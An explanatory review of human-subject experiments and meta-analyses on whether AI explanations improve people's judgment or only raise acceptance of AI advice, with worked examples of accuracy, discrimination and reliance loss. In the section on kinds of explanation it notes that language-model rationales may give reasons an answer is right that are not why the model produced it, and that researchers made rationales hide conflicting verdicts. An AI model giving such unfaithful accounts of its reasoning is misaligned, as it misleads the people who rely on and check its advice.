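# Do AI Explanations Improve Human Judgment or Only Increase Reliance?

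## What would it mean for an explanation to improve judgment?

Many AI systems recommend an answer or action and leave the decision to a person. For example, a model predicts that a borrower will default or that a mole is malignant, and a loan officer or doctor accepts or overrides the prediction. An explanation is any material provided with the recommendation to show why the AI made it or why it is right. Researchers in explainable AI develop explanations largely in the hope that people who can see the reasons will know when to accept a recommendation and when to override it. Experiments with human subjects test whether explanations have this effect.

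*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. One photograph showed churros with chocolate. The simulated AI had classified them as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and its recommendation was wrong. Its explanation consisted of four photographs of other plates that it counted as similar. A participant who compared those plates with the churros could spot the mistake. Another might glance at the photographs, assume the system had good grounds, and accept the recommendation. The same explanation would improve the first person's judgment but only make the second person more likely to agree with the AI. Counting correct answers is often not enough to tell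 these effects apart.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose an AI judges that the asking price of a used car is too high. Four kinds of explanation are common in the experiments:

- A feature attribution marks which parts of the input counted most towards the output: here, the mileage and the year of registration.
- An example-based explanation shows comparable cases, such as four similar cars with lower asking prices.
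- A counterfactual gives a small change to the input that would have flipped the output. With 30,000 fewer kilometres on the clock, the same price would have come out as reasonable.
- A rationale is an explanation in ordinary prose, usually written by a language model: "The price is high for a car of this age and mileage."

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation describes what actually produced the AI's output. An explanation can support an answer without being faithful. Feature attributions and counterfactuals at least aim to be faithful, since software derives them from the model itself, for instance by altering parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Rationales are not necessarily derived this way. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the supporting details in a language model's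 response give reasons why the answer is correct, which may not be the reasons why the model produced it.

In an experiment on used-car prices, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.1 judge each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. For half of the cars, the first two verdicts conflicted. The researchers' rules for the rationale behind the combined verdict forbade any wording that would reveal such a conflict, because they wanted to control who learned of it. People who read those rationales saw reasons for the combined verdict but no sign that the first two had conflicted.

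An explanation's faithfulness is also different from its usefulness to the person deciding. An unfaithful rationale may include the one fact that settles the question. A perfectly faithful attribution may show that mileage influenced the model's output without helping the buyer judge the price. The quality of an explanation can also differ from the quality of the recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes work on right recommendations with faulty explanations and on wrong recommendations with sound ones.

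### The standard experiment

Researchers usually pick questions with known answers so they can score every decision, and they set in advance how often the AI will be right. They then randomly assign participants to groups, or arms. In the full design, one arm works alone, one gets the AI's recommendation without an explanation (AI-only support), and one gets the recommendation with its explanation. Buçinca and colleagues used these three arms, with 24 plates of food and an AI that was right on 75% of them.

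An explanation's effect should be measured against people who saw only the AI's recommendation, because a comparison with people who worked alone credits the explanation with everything the recommendation did. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included both groups, using hard visual puzzles in which participants had to find a missing panel. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four arms with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the arms that added a rationale, a heatmap or a set of probabilities did not differ significantly from the arm that saw only the recommendation. Comparing the explained arms only with unaided people would make the explanations seem to add about thirty percentage points, even though they had no measurable effect beyond that of the recommendation. With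 20 people per arm, however, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Only the comparison between AI-only support and AI with an explanation isolates the effect of the explanation, because both include the AI's recommendation. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) therefore pools the two comparisons separately.

In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues also measured how the same people's accuracy changed at each step. The 27 participants answered each puzzle unaided, then could revise their response after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation.

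The arm without AI is still useful for testing complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Researchers can't establish that without knowing how well people do unaided.

### What the experimenters count

Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI's recommendation. Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The same person can make both errors, and a change in the display can reduce one while increasing the other.

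Discrimination measures how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. It is the share of right recommendations they follow minus the share of wrong ones they follow. Somebody who follows 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones has a discrimination of 50 points. Somebody who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores zero.

Reliance is hard to count because people sometimes agree with an AI only because they already thought the same. Where *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares a person's first answer with the final one, it therefore infers nothing about reliance from cases in which the first answer already matched the AI's. Many researchers ask for an answer before they reveal the recommendation and look only at the cases of initial disagreement. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a design in at least one experiment.

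Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object to the two-step design because many workplaces never ask for an independent first answer and people may cling to their first guess. A one-step design counts coincidental agreement as reliance, but this matters less when testing whether explanations help. Random assignment spreads that agreement evenly across the arms, so it inflates measured reliance in each without creating a difference between them.

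### Why ratings of trust will not do

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which concerns whether people act on the advice. Asking people whether they trust a system is easier than working out what they do with it, but Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a clerk with twenty files left at five o'clock may accept the recommendations of a system she distrusts.

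*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a loose link between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so one measure accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other.

Even if trust ratings closely tracked how often people follow recommendations, they would not show whether those recommendations were right. Buçinca and colleagues gave participants two styles of explanation, photographs of similar plates and a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught the AI's errors better with the photographs. In a companion experiment, where the task was to predict the AI's answer, people preferred the photographs. Confidence is no better a guide. In the staged puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, average confidence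 on a five-point scale was 3.66 at the start and 3.61 after the recommendation. It rose to 3.81 after the explanation, the only step that did not improve accuracy.

### How accuracy can rise while discrimination stands still

Behaviour can mislead too, if the only behaviour on record is the number of correct decisions. Take a task with two options, such as whether a price is fair, and an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations people follow 70% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations they follow 85% and 65%. (These figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic clean.)

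| Out of 100 cases | AI-only support | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 56 | 68 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 | 13 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 75 |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |

A decision is correct when the person follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one, so the number of correct decisions rises from 56 + 10 = 66 without explanations to 68 + 7 = 75 with them. Discrimination does not change. The total rises because people accept more recommendations, and the AI is usually right, but they also accept 13 wrong recommendations instead of 10. Accepting every recommendation would give 80 correct decisions and a discrimination of zero, so the person and the AI together still do worse than the AI alone.

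An explanation that only helped people spot wrong recommendations could lead to the same score. If people still followed 70% of the right recommendations, they would reach 75 correct decisions by rejecting 19 of the 20 wrong ones.

The general rule takes only a few lines. Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the share of right recommendations that people follow, and w the share of wrong ones that they follow. Then

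accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w).

Now suppose that an explanation raises r and w by the same amount d. The first term grows by p·d and the second shrinks by (1 − p)·d, so

change in accuracy = p·d − (1 − p)·d = d(2p − 1).

With p = 0.8 and d = 15 points, this gives the nine-point gain in the example. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same shift in behaviour gives a gain of three points. At p = 0.5 there is no gain, and at p = 0.4 there is a loss of three points. Only the AI's error rate differs between these cases; the people and the explanations are the same. A gain found with a good AI may therefore not hold with a worse one, or on harder cases where the good AI makes more mistakes.

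Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues derive the same slope, 2p − 1, for people who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. They also use two hypothetical explanations to show how little one can learn from an accuracy score. The AI is correct 70% of the time, and people start out following half of its recommendations at random, which gives them 50% accuracy. With the first explanation, they follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, even though people reject all of the AI's wrong recommendations with the first explanation and none with the second.

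The rule assumes two options. With more, rejecting a wrong recommendation does not guarantee the right answer, so accepting it reduces accuracy by less and the break-even point lies below 0.5. The rule also assumes that r and w shift equally, but explanations might instead lead people to take the AI's answer in a randomly chosen share s of cases. Accuracy then changes by s(p − a), where a is people's accuracy beforehand, so it falls whenever the AI is less accurate than they were, even if the AI is right more than half the time. Discrimination also falls if people had been rejecting wrong recommendations more often than right ones, because acceptance then rises more for the wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues similarly warn that greater adherence could lower accuracy if people were more reliable than the AI.

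Their used-car experiment provides real figures to compare with the invented ones. The 240 participants, none of them professional dealers or appraisers, each judged 16 listings with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of them. With rationales, people followed 74.6% of the right recommendations, up from 69.9%, and 62.3% of the wrong ones, up from 60.0%. Their accuracy rose by about three points. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, rose from about 10 points to 12, but that increase was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

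The pattern is clearer among participants who saw the rationales together with the AI's separate verdicts from photographs and specifications. They followed 9.6 percentage points more of the right recommendations and 8.4 points more of the wrong ones than people who saw only the combined verdict. By the rule, an equal shift of nine points would raise accuracy by 4.5 points, and the actual rise was 5.1, from 61.8% to 66.9%. In every condition, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the AI's recommendations.

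A flat accuracy score can be as misleading as a rising one. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions, but participants seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when the system also displayed predicted outcomes.

Some explanations do help people tell good recommendations from bad. Cohen and colleagues gave people logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on 60% of them. With AI-only support, participants agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and replaced 27.5% of its wrong answers with the correct one. When a language model also provided rationales, they agreed with 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, still less than half. A general rise in agreement with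 the AI could not explain both increases. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, compared with the AI's own 60%. The study was small, with 20 people per arm, and because no group worked without the AI, it doesn't show whether people did better with the AI and rationales than they would have alone.

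## Do explanations raise accuracy on average?

The effect of explanations on accuracy varies between experiments. When Cohen and colleagues added rationales to an AI's recommendations, accuracy rose by 24 points on LSAT questions but did not measurably change on visual puzzles. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such experiments, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones.

A five-point gain means more on a task where everyone scores about the same than on one where scores vary widely. Meta-analysts therefore often pool standardised differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If people average 72% with explanations and 70% without, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the standardised difference is 0.2. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

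### The meta-analyses of 2022 and 2024

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, started from 393 articles and kept nine that reported comparable measures of accuracy. Six of these compared AI support with and without explanations, giving 11 comparisons with about 1,000 participants in all. The average difference was 0.07 in favour of explanations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30, which is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a modest gain. In two of the 11 comparisons, the only explanation was a score showing how confident the AI was.

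*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to test for complementary performance. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them, which is not a significant difference.

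Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less effort into studying explanations, but their evidence is indirect. An experiment qualified for their analysis if it measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It did not also need a group that received AI support without explanations. The figures of 0.25 and 0.21 therefore come largely from different experiments, and differences in their tasks, participants or AIs could mask an effect of explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue from the same data that the result for explanations depends on whether participants received outcome feedback.

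Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

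### The meta-analysis of 2026

Haag compared explanations directly with AI-only support, using a larger set of studies than Schemmer and colleagues had. Few of the experiments in the search could answer the question. Haag excluded 101 articles because they did not measure how well people performed the task, and another 82 because they lacked a suitable control group. The final 27 articles contained 33 studies.

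Among 7,706 participants, explanations raised accuracy over AI-only support by a standardised difference of 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The estimate stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 when Haag left out each study in turn.

In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used to compare explanations with AI-only support, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from about 5 to 12 percentage points. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations is therefore about half a point to one point of accuracy. Someone who would get 70 out of 100 cases right with AI-only support would get about 71 right with explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person with AI-only support about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

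One more correct decision in a hundred could be worthwhile for a bank that makes thousands of decisions a day. But Haag pooled only accuracy, so the figure doesn't account for the time people spend reading explanations.

An effect this small is also very hard to detect in a single experiment. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting it, but the largest arm in the comparison by Schemmer and colleagues had 160. Most experiments of that size would find no significant difference whether the true effect was 0.09 or zero, so a single null result is weak evidence against a small benefit.

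### Why the comparison with unaided people flatters explanations

All three meta-analyses also include a comparison with people who worked alone, and it gives a far larger figure.

| Meta-analysis | AI support compared with unaided people | Explanations compared with AI-only support |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | not measured |
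| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

In the first column, the figures from Haag and from Schemmer and colleagues cover only people who saw explanations. The figure from Vaccaro and colleagues also covers people who used an AI without explanations. When Vaccaro and colleagues separated the two groups, people with an AI outperformed unaided people by 0.62 with explanations and by 0.65 without them, which suggests that the benefit comes from the AI rather than the explanations.

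Comparing people who see explanations with unaided people exaggerates the benefit of the explanations, even where they seem to have helped. In Schemmer and colleagues' figures for the experiment with plates of food, people judged 46.5% of the plates correctly alone, 68% with the AI's recommendation and 74% with explanations as well. The explanations added six percentage points, but would appear to have added 27.5 if the comparison were with unaided people.

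Selective publication may inflate this comparison further. Vaccaro and colleagues found that less precise experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people, a common sign that disappointing results stay unpublished. They found no such sign when they compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Haag found none in either comparison in the table.

### How much the results vary

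Heterogeneity is variation between experiments beyond what chance would produce. Even if explanations had the same effect everywhere, results would differ somewhat because each experiment samples different people. The statistic I² estimates the share of the variation that is not due to this sampling error. Haag reports an I² of 50% for the comparison with AI-only support and 86% for the comparison with unaided people.

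A prediction interval is easier to interpret because it gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar experiment would probably fall. Schemmer and colleagues put this interval at −0.59 to 0.74 for AI support with explanations compared with AI support alone. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the interval ranges from a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven. Explanations could therefore help or hurt considerably in particular settings even though their average effect is near zero.

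Two experiments by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), which Schemmer and colleagues include, had different results with the same kind of explanation. The explanations were rules naming the facts that were enough to determine the AI's answer. When participants predicted people's incomes, accuracy was 70% with the AI's answer alone and 73% with the rules added. When they predicted whether defendants would reoffend, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 60% with the rules.

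Much of the variation in Haag's comparison with AI-only support came from five unusual results. Without them, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average hardly changed, at 0.10. But removing the most extreme results tends to make the rest look uniform, and those five may be the settings where explanations had unusual effects.

The type of explanation does not account for the differences. Compared with AI-only support, Haag found an effect of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for feature attributions differs significantly from zero. This does not show that they work best, because the intervals around the other two are wide and a direct test found no significant difference between the types (p = 0.49). Haag did not compare prose rationales.

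Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. Counterfactuals, for example, might help people explore how a system works but only slow them down when they have to classify cases quickly. This is plausible, but Haag did not test it. Haag also could not test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, because most studies did not report the relevant measures or were too similar. This is a serious gap because, by the d(2p − 1) rule, a rise in acceptance that helps when the AI is good hurts when it is bad.

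### Risk of bias

Weak methods can make an intervention look better than it is. For example, if researchers exclude participants after assigning them to groups, and those excluded from the explanation group mostly did badly, that group's average accuracy will rise even if the explanations had no effect.

Haag assessed the risk of bias in each of the 33 studies with RoB 2, a checklist for randomised trials. Missing outcome data and the measurement of accuracy caused little concern. The main weakness was that many articles did not describe how researchers assigned participants to groups or report whether the groups were alike at the start. Some researchers had also excluded eligible participants after assignment, or had published no analysis plan in advance.

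Haag rated 17 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. Compared with AI-only support, explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the gain would be half a point in low-risk studies and almost three points in high-risk ones. The differences between the groups were statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the effect in low-risk studies was not distinguishable from zero.

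Excluding the four high-risk studies, which are the weakest, lowers the overall estimate to 0.07, and its interval, −0.01 to 0.15, includes zero. The overall result is therefore significant only when those studies are included. Explanations may still have an effect, since 0.07 is close to the original estimate and most of the interval is positive, but a gain of less than one percentage point is now a better estimate than a larger one.

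The pattern depends on only four studies, which may differ from the others in their tasks or explanations as well as their methods. In the comparison with unaided people, however, low-risk studies had a larger average effect than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), although that difference could be due to chance. Haag was also lenient in one respect, counting a study as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a plan published in advance, because such plans are uncommon in much of this research.

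### What average accuracy hides

A one-point gain in accuracy, roughly Haag's average, could come from an equal rise in acceptance of right and wrong advice or from people getting better at telling them apart. Pooled accuracy does not distinguish the two. For example, a meta-analysis of accuracy would count the rationales in the used-car experiment in favour of explanations, but Mishra and colleagues caution against reading the gain as evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

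Opposite effects can also cancel out. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. Accuracy was 52.5% with AI-only support and between 51.8% and 52.6% with three kinds of highlighting. Accuracy barely changed because people who saw highlighted words tended to miss more of the toxic comments but wrongly flag fewer of the harmless ones. This difference would matter to a moderator who cares more about one of these errors than the other.

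All the studies in Haag's analysis used classification tasks in which each decision was objectively right or wrong, such as predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan. Haag excluded tasks that required a ranking or an estimate on a continuous scale. The average also doesn't cover decisions with no agreed answer, because researchers can't score those for accuracy.

Even when answers can be checked against a key, average accuracy can stay the same while people's reliance on the AI gets worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model led people to follow the AI more often without meaningfully changing their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions.

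## Do people follow wrong recommendations more often when they are explained?

People often follow wrong recommendations that come with no explanation, as the used-car experiment showed. To find out whether explanations make this more common, researchers must score cases where the AI was right separately from cases where it was wrong.

### An AI no better than the people it advises

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used AIs that were much better at the task than the participants. In the results they list, from spotting fake hotel reviews to predicting house prices, the AI would have done better alone than with a person making the final decision. With such an AI, people can do better simply by following its recommendations more often, even if their own judgment hasn't improved.

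They therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, and unaided people in pilot tests scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. The third task was 20 LSAT questions with four options each, on which the AI scored 65% and people in the pilot 67%. About 100 crowd workers completed each task in each condition. They learned after every answer whether it was right, and those judging reviews earned an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by accepting every AI recommendation.

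One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, such as 62.7%. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. In the review tasks, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict. Some groups saw highlights for both possible verdicts, and others saw highlights for both only when the AI's confidence was low. In one version, a researcher rather than software chose the phrases to highlight.

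For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote arguments of one or two sentences, drawing those for the right answers from a test-preparation book. The book had no arguments for the wrong answers, so the researcher made up one for each in the same tone and at the same length. Because the explanations were similar in style, participants could spot a wrong recommendation only by finding the flaw in its logic.

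On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw highlighted phrases supporting the recommendation scored 88%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and phrases chosen by a researcher worked no better than those chosen by software.

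On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations for the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so average accuracy stayed flat. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

In the beer task, explanations seem to have increased acceptance of wrong recommendations more than acceptance of right ones, and so reduced discrimination. The AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on eight. By the d(2p − 1) rule, an equal rise in acceptance of right and wrong recommendations would have increased accuracy by about two-thirds of that rise, but accuracy did not increase. One reason may be that people were already accepting most of the right recommendations. An accuracy of 89% is possible only if they followed at least 87% of them, whereas they could still accept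 many more of the wrong ones. This inference is uncertain because Bansal and colleagues report only directions and a chart, without significance tests, for right and wrong recommendations separately.

For book reviews, however, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 5% higher with explanations than without. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people found those reviews easy. Participants could judge for themselves that the AI was wrong, and the feedback confirmed it. One wrote that they stopped taking the AI's advice after getting two answers wrong. In the coded comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

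The same comments suggest why explanations did so little to help people notice errors elsewhere. About 42% of the people who had explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, fewer than the 9% who described using the highlights to read faster.

The comparison group also saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment measures what explanations add when people can already see how unsure the AI is. This is a demanding comparison because the confidence score alone was a good guide to where to be careful. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews fell in the less confident half of the cases.

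### Results from other experiments

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* found no evidence that explanations made people follow the AI more often, although Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had expected them to. Of the 300 participants in the experiments on incomes and reoffending, 100 saw the AI's predictions alone, 100 saw the predictions with rules explaining them, and 100 saw no predictions. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rules had no detectable effect on the size of that difference or on how often people followed the AI overall (p = 0.62).

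This result is fairly weak evidence against the idea that any explanation causes overreliance. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one. Participants may also have paid little attention to the rules, since they decided about as fast with them as without. When asked about their strategy, 80 people described using the facts of the case and did not mention the AI, 39 described using both, and only 16 said they mainly followed the AI. As in the book task, participants also got feedback after every decision, so they could learn how often the AI was wrong.

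Explanations may also lead to overreliance by taking up people's attention, even if they don't persuade anyone. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with the help of a model, and let only some of them see how it worked. According to the summary in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, those people were worse than the others at detecting the model's mistakes, probably because of information overload. For example, a buyer studying how much a model adds for each bathroom may not notice that the house is unusual.

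The lending experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation* tested an explanation based on the consequences of each decision. Participants decided whether to grant each of 12 loans, and the AI was right on eight. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. A second group also saw the profit or loss the AI predicted from lending and from refusing. A third saw how much weight the AI gave to each kind of information, such as income or credit score.

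| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only support | 79.8% | 62.0% | 18 points |
| With predicted outcomes | 83.8% | 70.9% | 13 points |
| With feature weights | 81.6% | 62.5% | 19 points |

(The figures for right recommendations under AI-only support and with feature weights follow from the accuracy scores that the article gives.)

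Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, so the rise from 62.0% to 70.9% amounts to roughly one additional mistake for every three participants. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.14) with 121 participants, and the researchers call the study a pilot.

Most of the extra reliance came from recommendations to refuse a loan. When the AI predicted a loss from lending, people followed its advice 80.6% of the time with an explanation and 70.7% without one. When it predicted a gain, the three groups behaved similarly. The researchers had expected this from prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. The difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08). If the difference is real, the predicted loss deterred people from lending, though a figure of a few hundred dollars gave them no way to check whether the prediction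 was sound.

The feature weights in the same experiment had almost no effect on overreliance. They described the model as a whole and were the same for every applicant, so they could not have helped anyone see which recommendations were wrong.

Even an explanation that contains no information can make people accept an AI's recommendation more often. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. In the ranking that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) take from that experiment in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, people accepted the AI's verdict more often when it came with randomly placed highlights than when it came alone, and more often still when the highlights were genuine. Their accuracy followed the same order,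 as one would expect with such an accurate AI.

### Is too much reliance the real problem?

Guo and colleagues dispute the usual reading of these experiments because it defines overreliance by whether the recommendation turns out to be wrong, which the person could not know in advance. Following a doctor who is right nine times out of ten is sensible even when the doctor turns out to be wrong. The usual definition can also lead to a contradiction. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often trace the lost accuracy to wrong recommendations that people accepted, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

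Guo and colleagues replace this definition with a comparison to an ideal decision-maker. They define the level of reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's. The ideal decision-maker chooses between the same two answers, but knows how likely each is to be right in each case and always picks the likelier one.

They then work out four scores. The baseline, R₀, is what someone would get by always using the AI's answers or always using the person's, whichever is better overall. The benchmark, R, is the score of the ideal decision-maker. B is the score that people actually achieved. The remaining score, Rₘ, belongs to an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as people did but can choose the best cases in which to do so. These give two kinds of loss:

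reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the price of following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the price of following it in the wrong cases. (It is related to discrimination as defined earlier, but Guo and colleagues measure it in lost score.)

A person can follow an AI about as often as they should and still follow it on the wrong questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person and an AI disagree on 20 questions with two options, and the AI is right on 12 of them. Always following the AI gives 12 correct answers, and a perfect chooser gets all 20. The person follows the AI 13 times, once more than the ideal, but only nine of those recommendations are right, so the person gets 13 correct answers. A perfect chooser who also had to follow the AI 13 times would get 19. Out of a possible gain of eight over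 always following the AI, the person therefore loses one answer by following it too often (the reliance loss) and six by misjudging which recommendations to follow (the discrimination loss). Telling this person to trust the AI less would recover at most one answer.

Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they applied the method to the LSAT data from Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker in every condition, so they relied on it too much in this sense as well. But this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the lost score came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. None of the explanations significantly reduced either kind of loss.

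The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues let it learn from the experiment's own results, which in effect reveals whether the AI was right on each question, so no real person could do as well. They reached the same conclusions with a coarser version that groups similar cases together and so reveals less. The method also cannot show whether people misjudged the AI's chances of being right or their own, and the reanalysis did not cover the review tasks.

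These findings are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues. Explanations can lead people to accept more wrong answers even if their overall level of reliance is close to ideal, because that level doesn't measure which answers they accept. The findings do change the remedy, since general warnings about the AI or general efforts to build trust in it would shift the level of reliance but leave most of the loss in place. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that show where the AI tends to be right or wrong, instead of only how it reaches its answers. The conclusion that reliance is close to ideal also depends on counting all errors equally, as the LSAT score does. Where accepting a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a cancer missed on a scan, the same level of reliance could be much too high.

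### Why similar cases may work better than highlighted features

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) includes roughly the kind of explanation that Guo and colleagues ask for. In the study, 26 people thought aloud while judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions an online biography described. Each participant first answered 16 cases without the AI, then saw the same cases in a new order with the AI's recommendations, half explained with feature attributions and half with examples. The examples were the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on six.

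With feature attributions, people scored 60.6% on incomes and 64.4% on professions, close to the 61.1% and 60.0% they had scored alone. With examples, they scored 71.1% and 71.2%. The AI alone scored 62.5%, so only the examples produced complementary performance.

Chen and colleagues publish the number of decisions of each kind, and adding them up over both tasks shows where the difference arose.

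| | Cases | Correct when unaided | Correct with AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions, AI right | 130 | 95 | 114 |
| Feature attributions, AI wrong | 78 | 31 | 16 |
| Examples, AI right | 130 | 88 | 114 |
| Examples, AI wrong | 78 | 38 | 34 |

When the AI was right, people did equally well with feature attributions and with examples. When it was wrong, those shown feature attributions lost about half of the correct answers they had given alone, while those shown examples kept most of theirs.

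Chen and colleagues identified three ways people came to override the AI, based on what participants said as they worked. Some had a strong sense of the answer that contradicted the recommendation. For example, one participant who knew that truck drivers can earn good money ignored a prediction of low income. Others found something in the explanation that discredited the recommendation, such as heavy weight on a detail they thought trivial. Some also saw signs that the AI was unreliable in that case.

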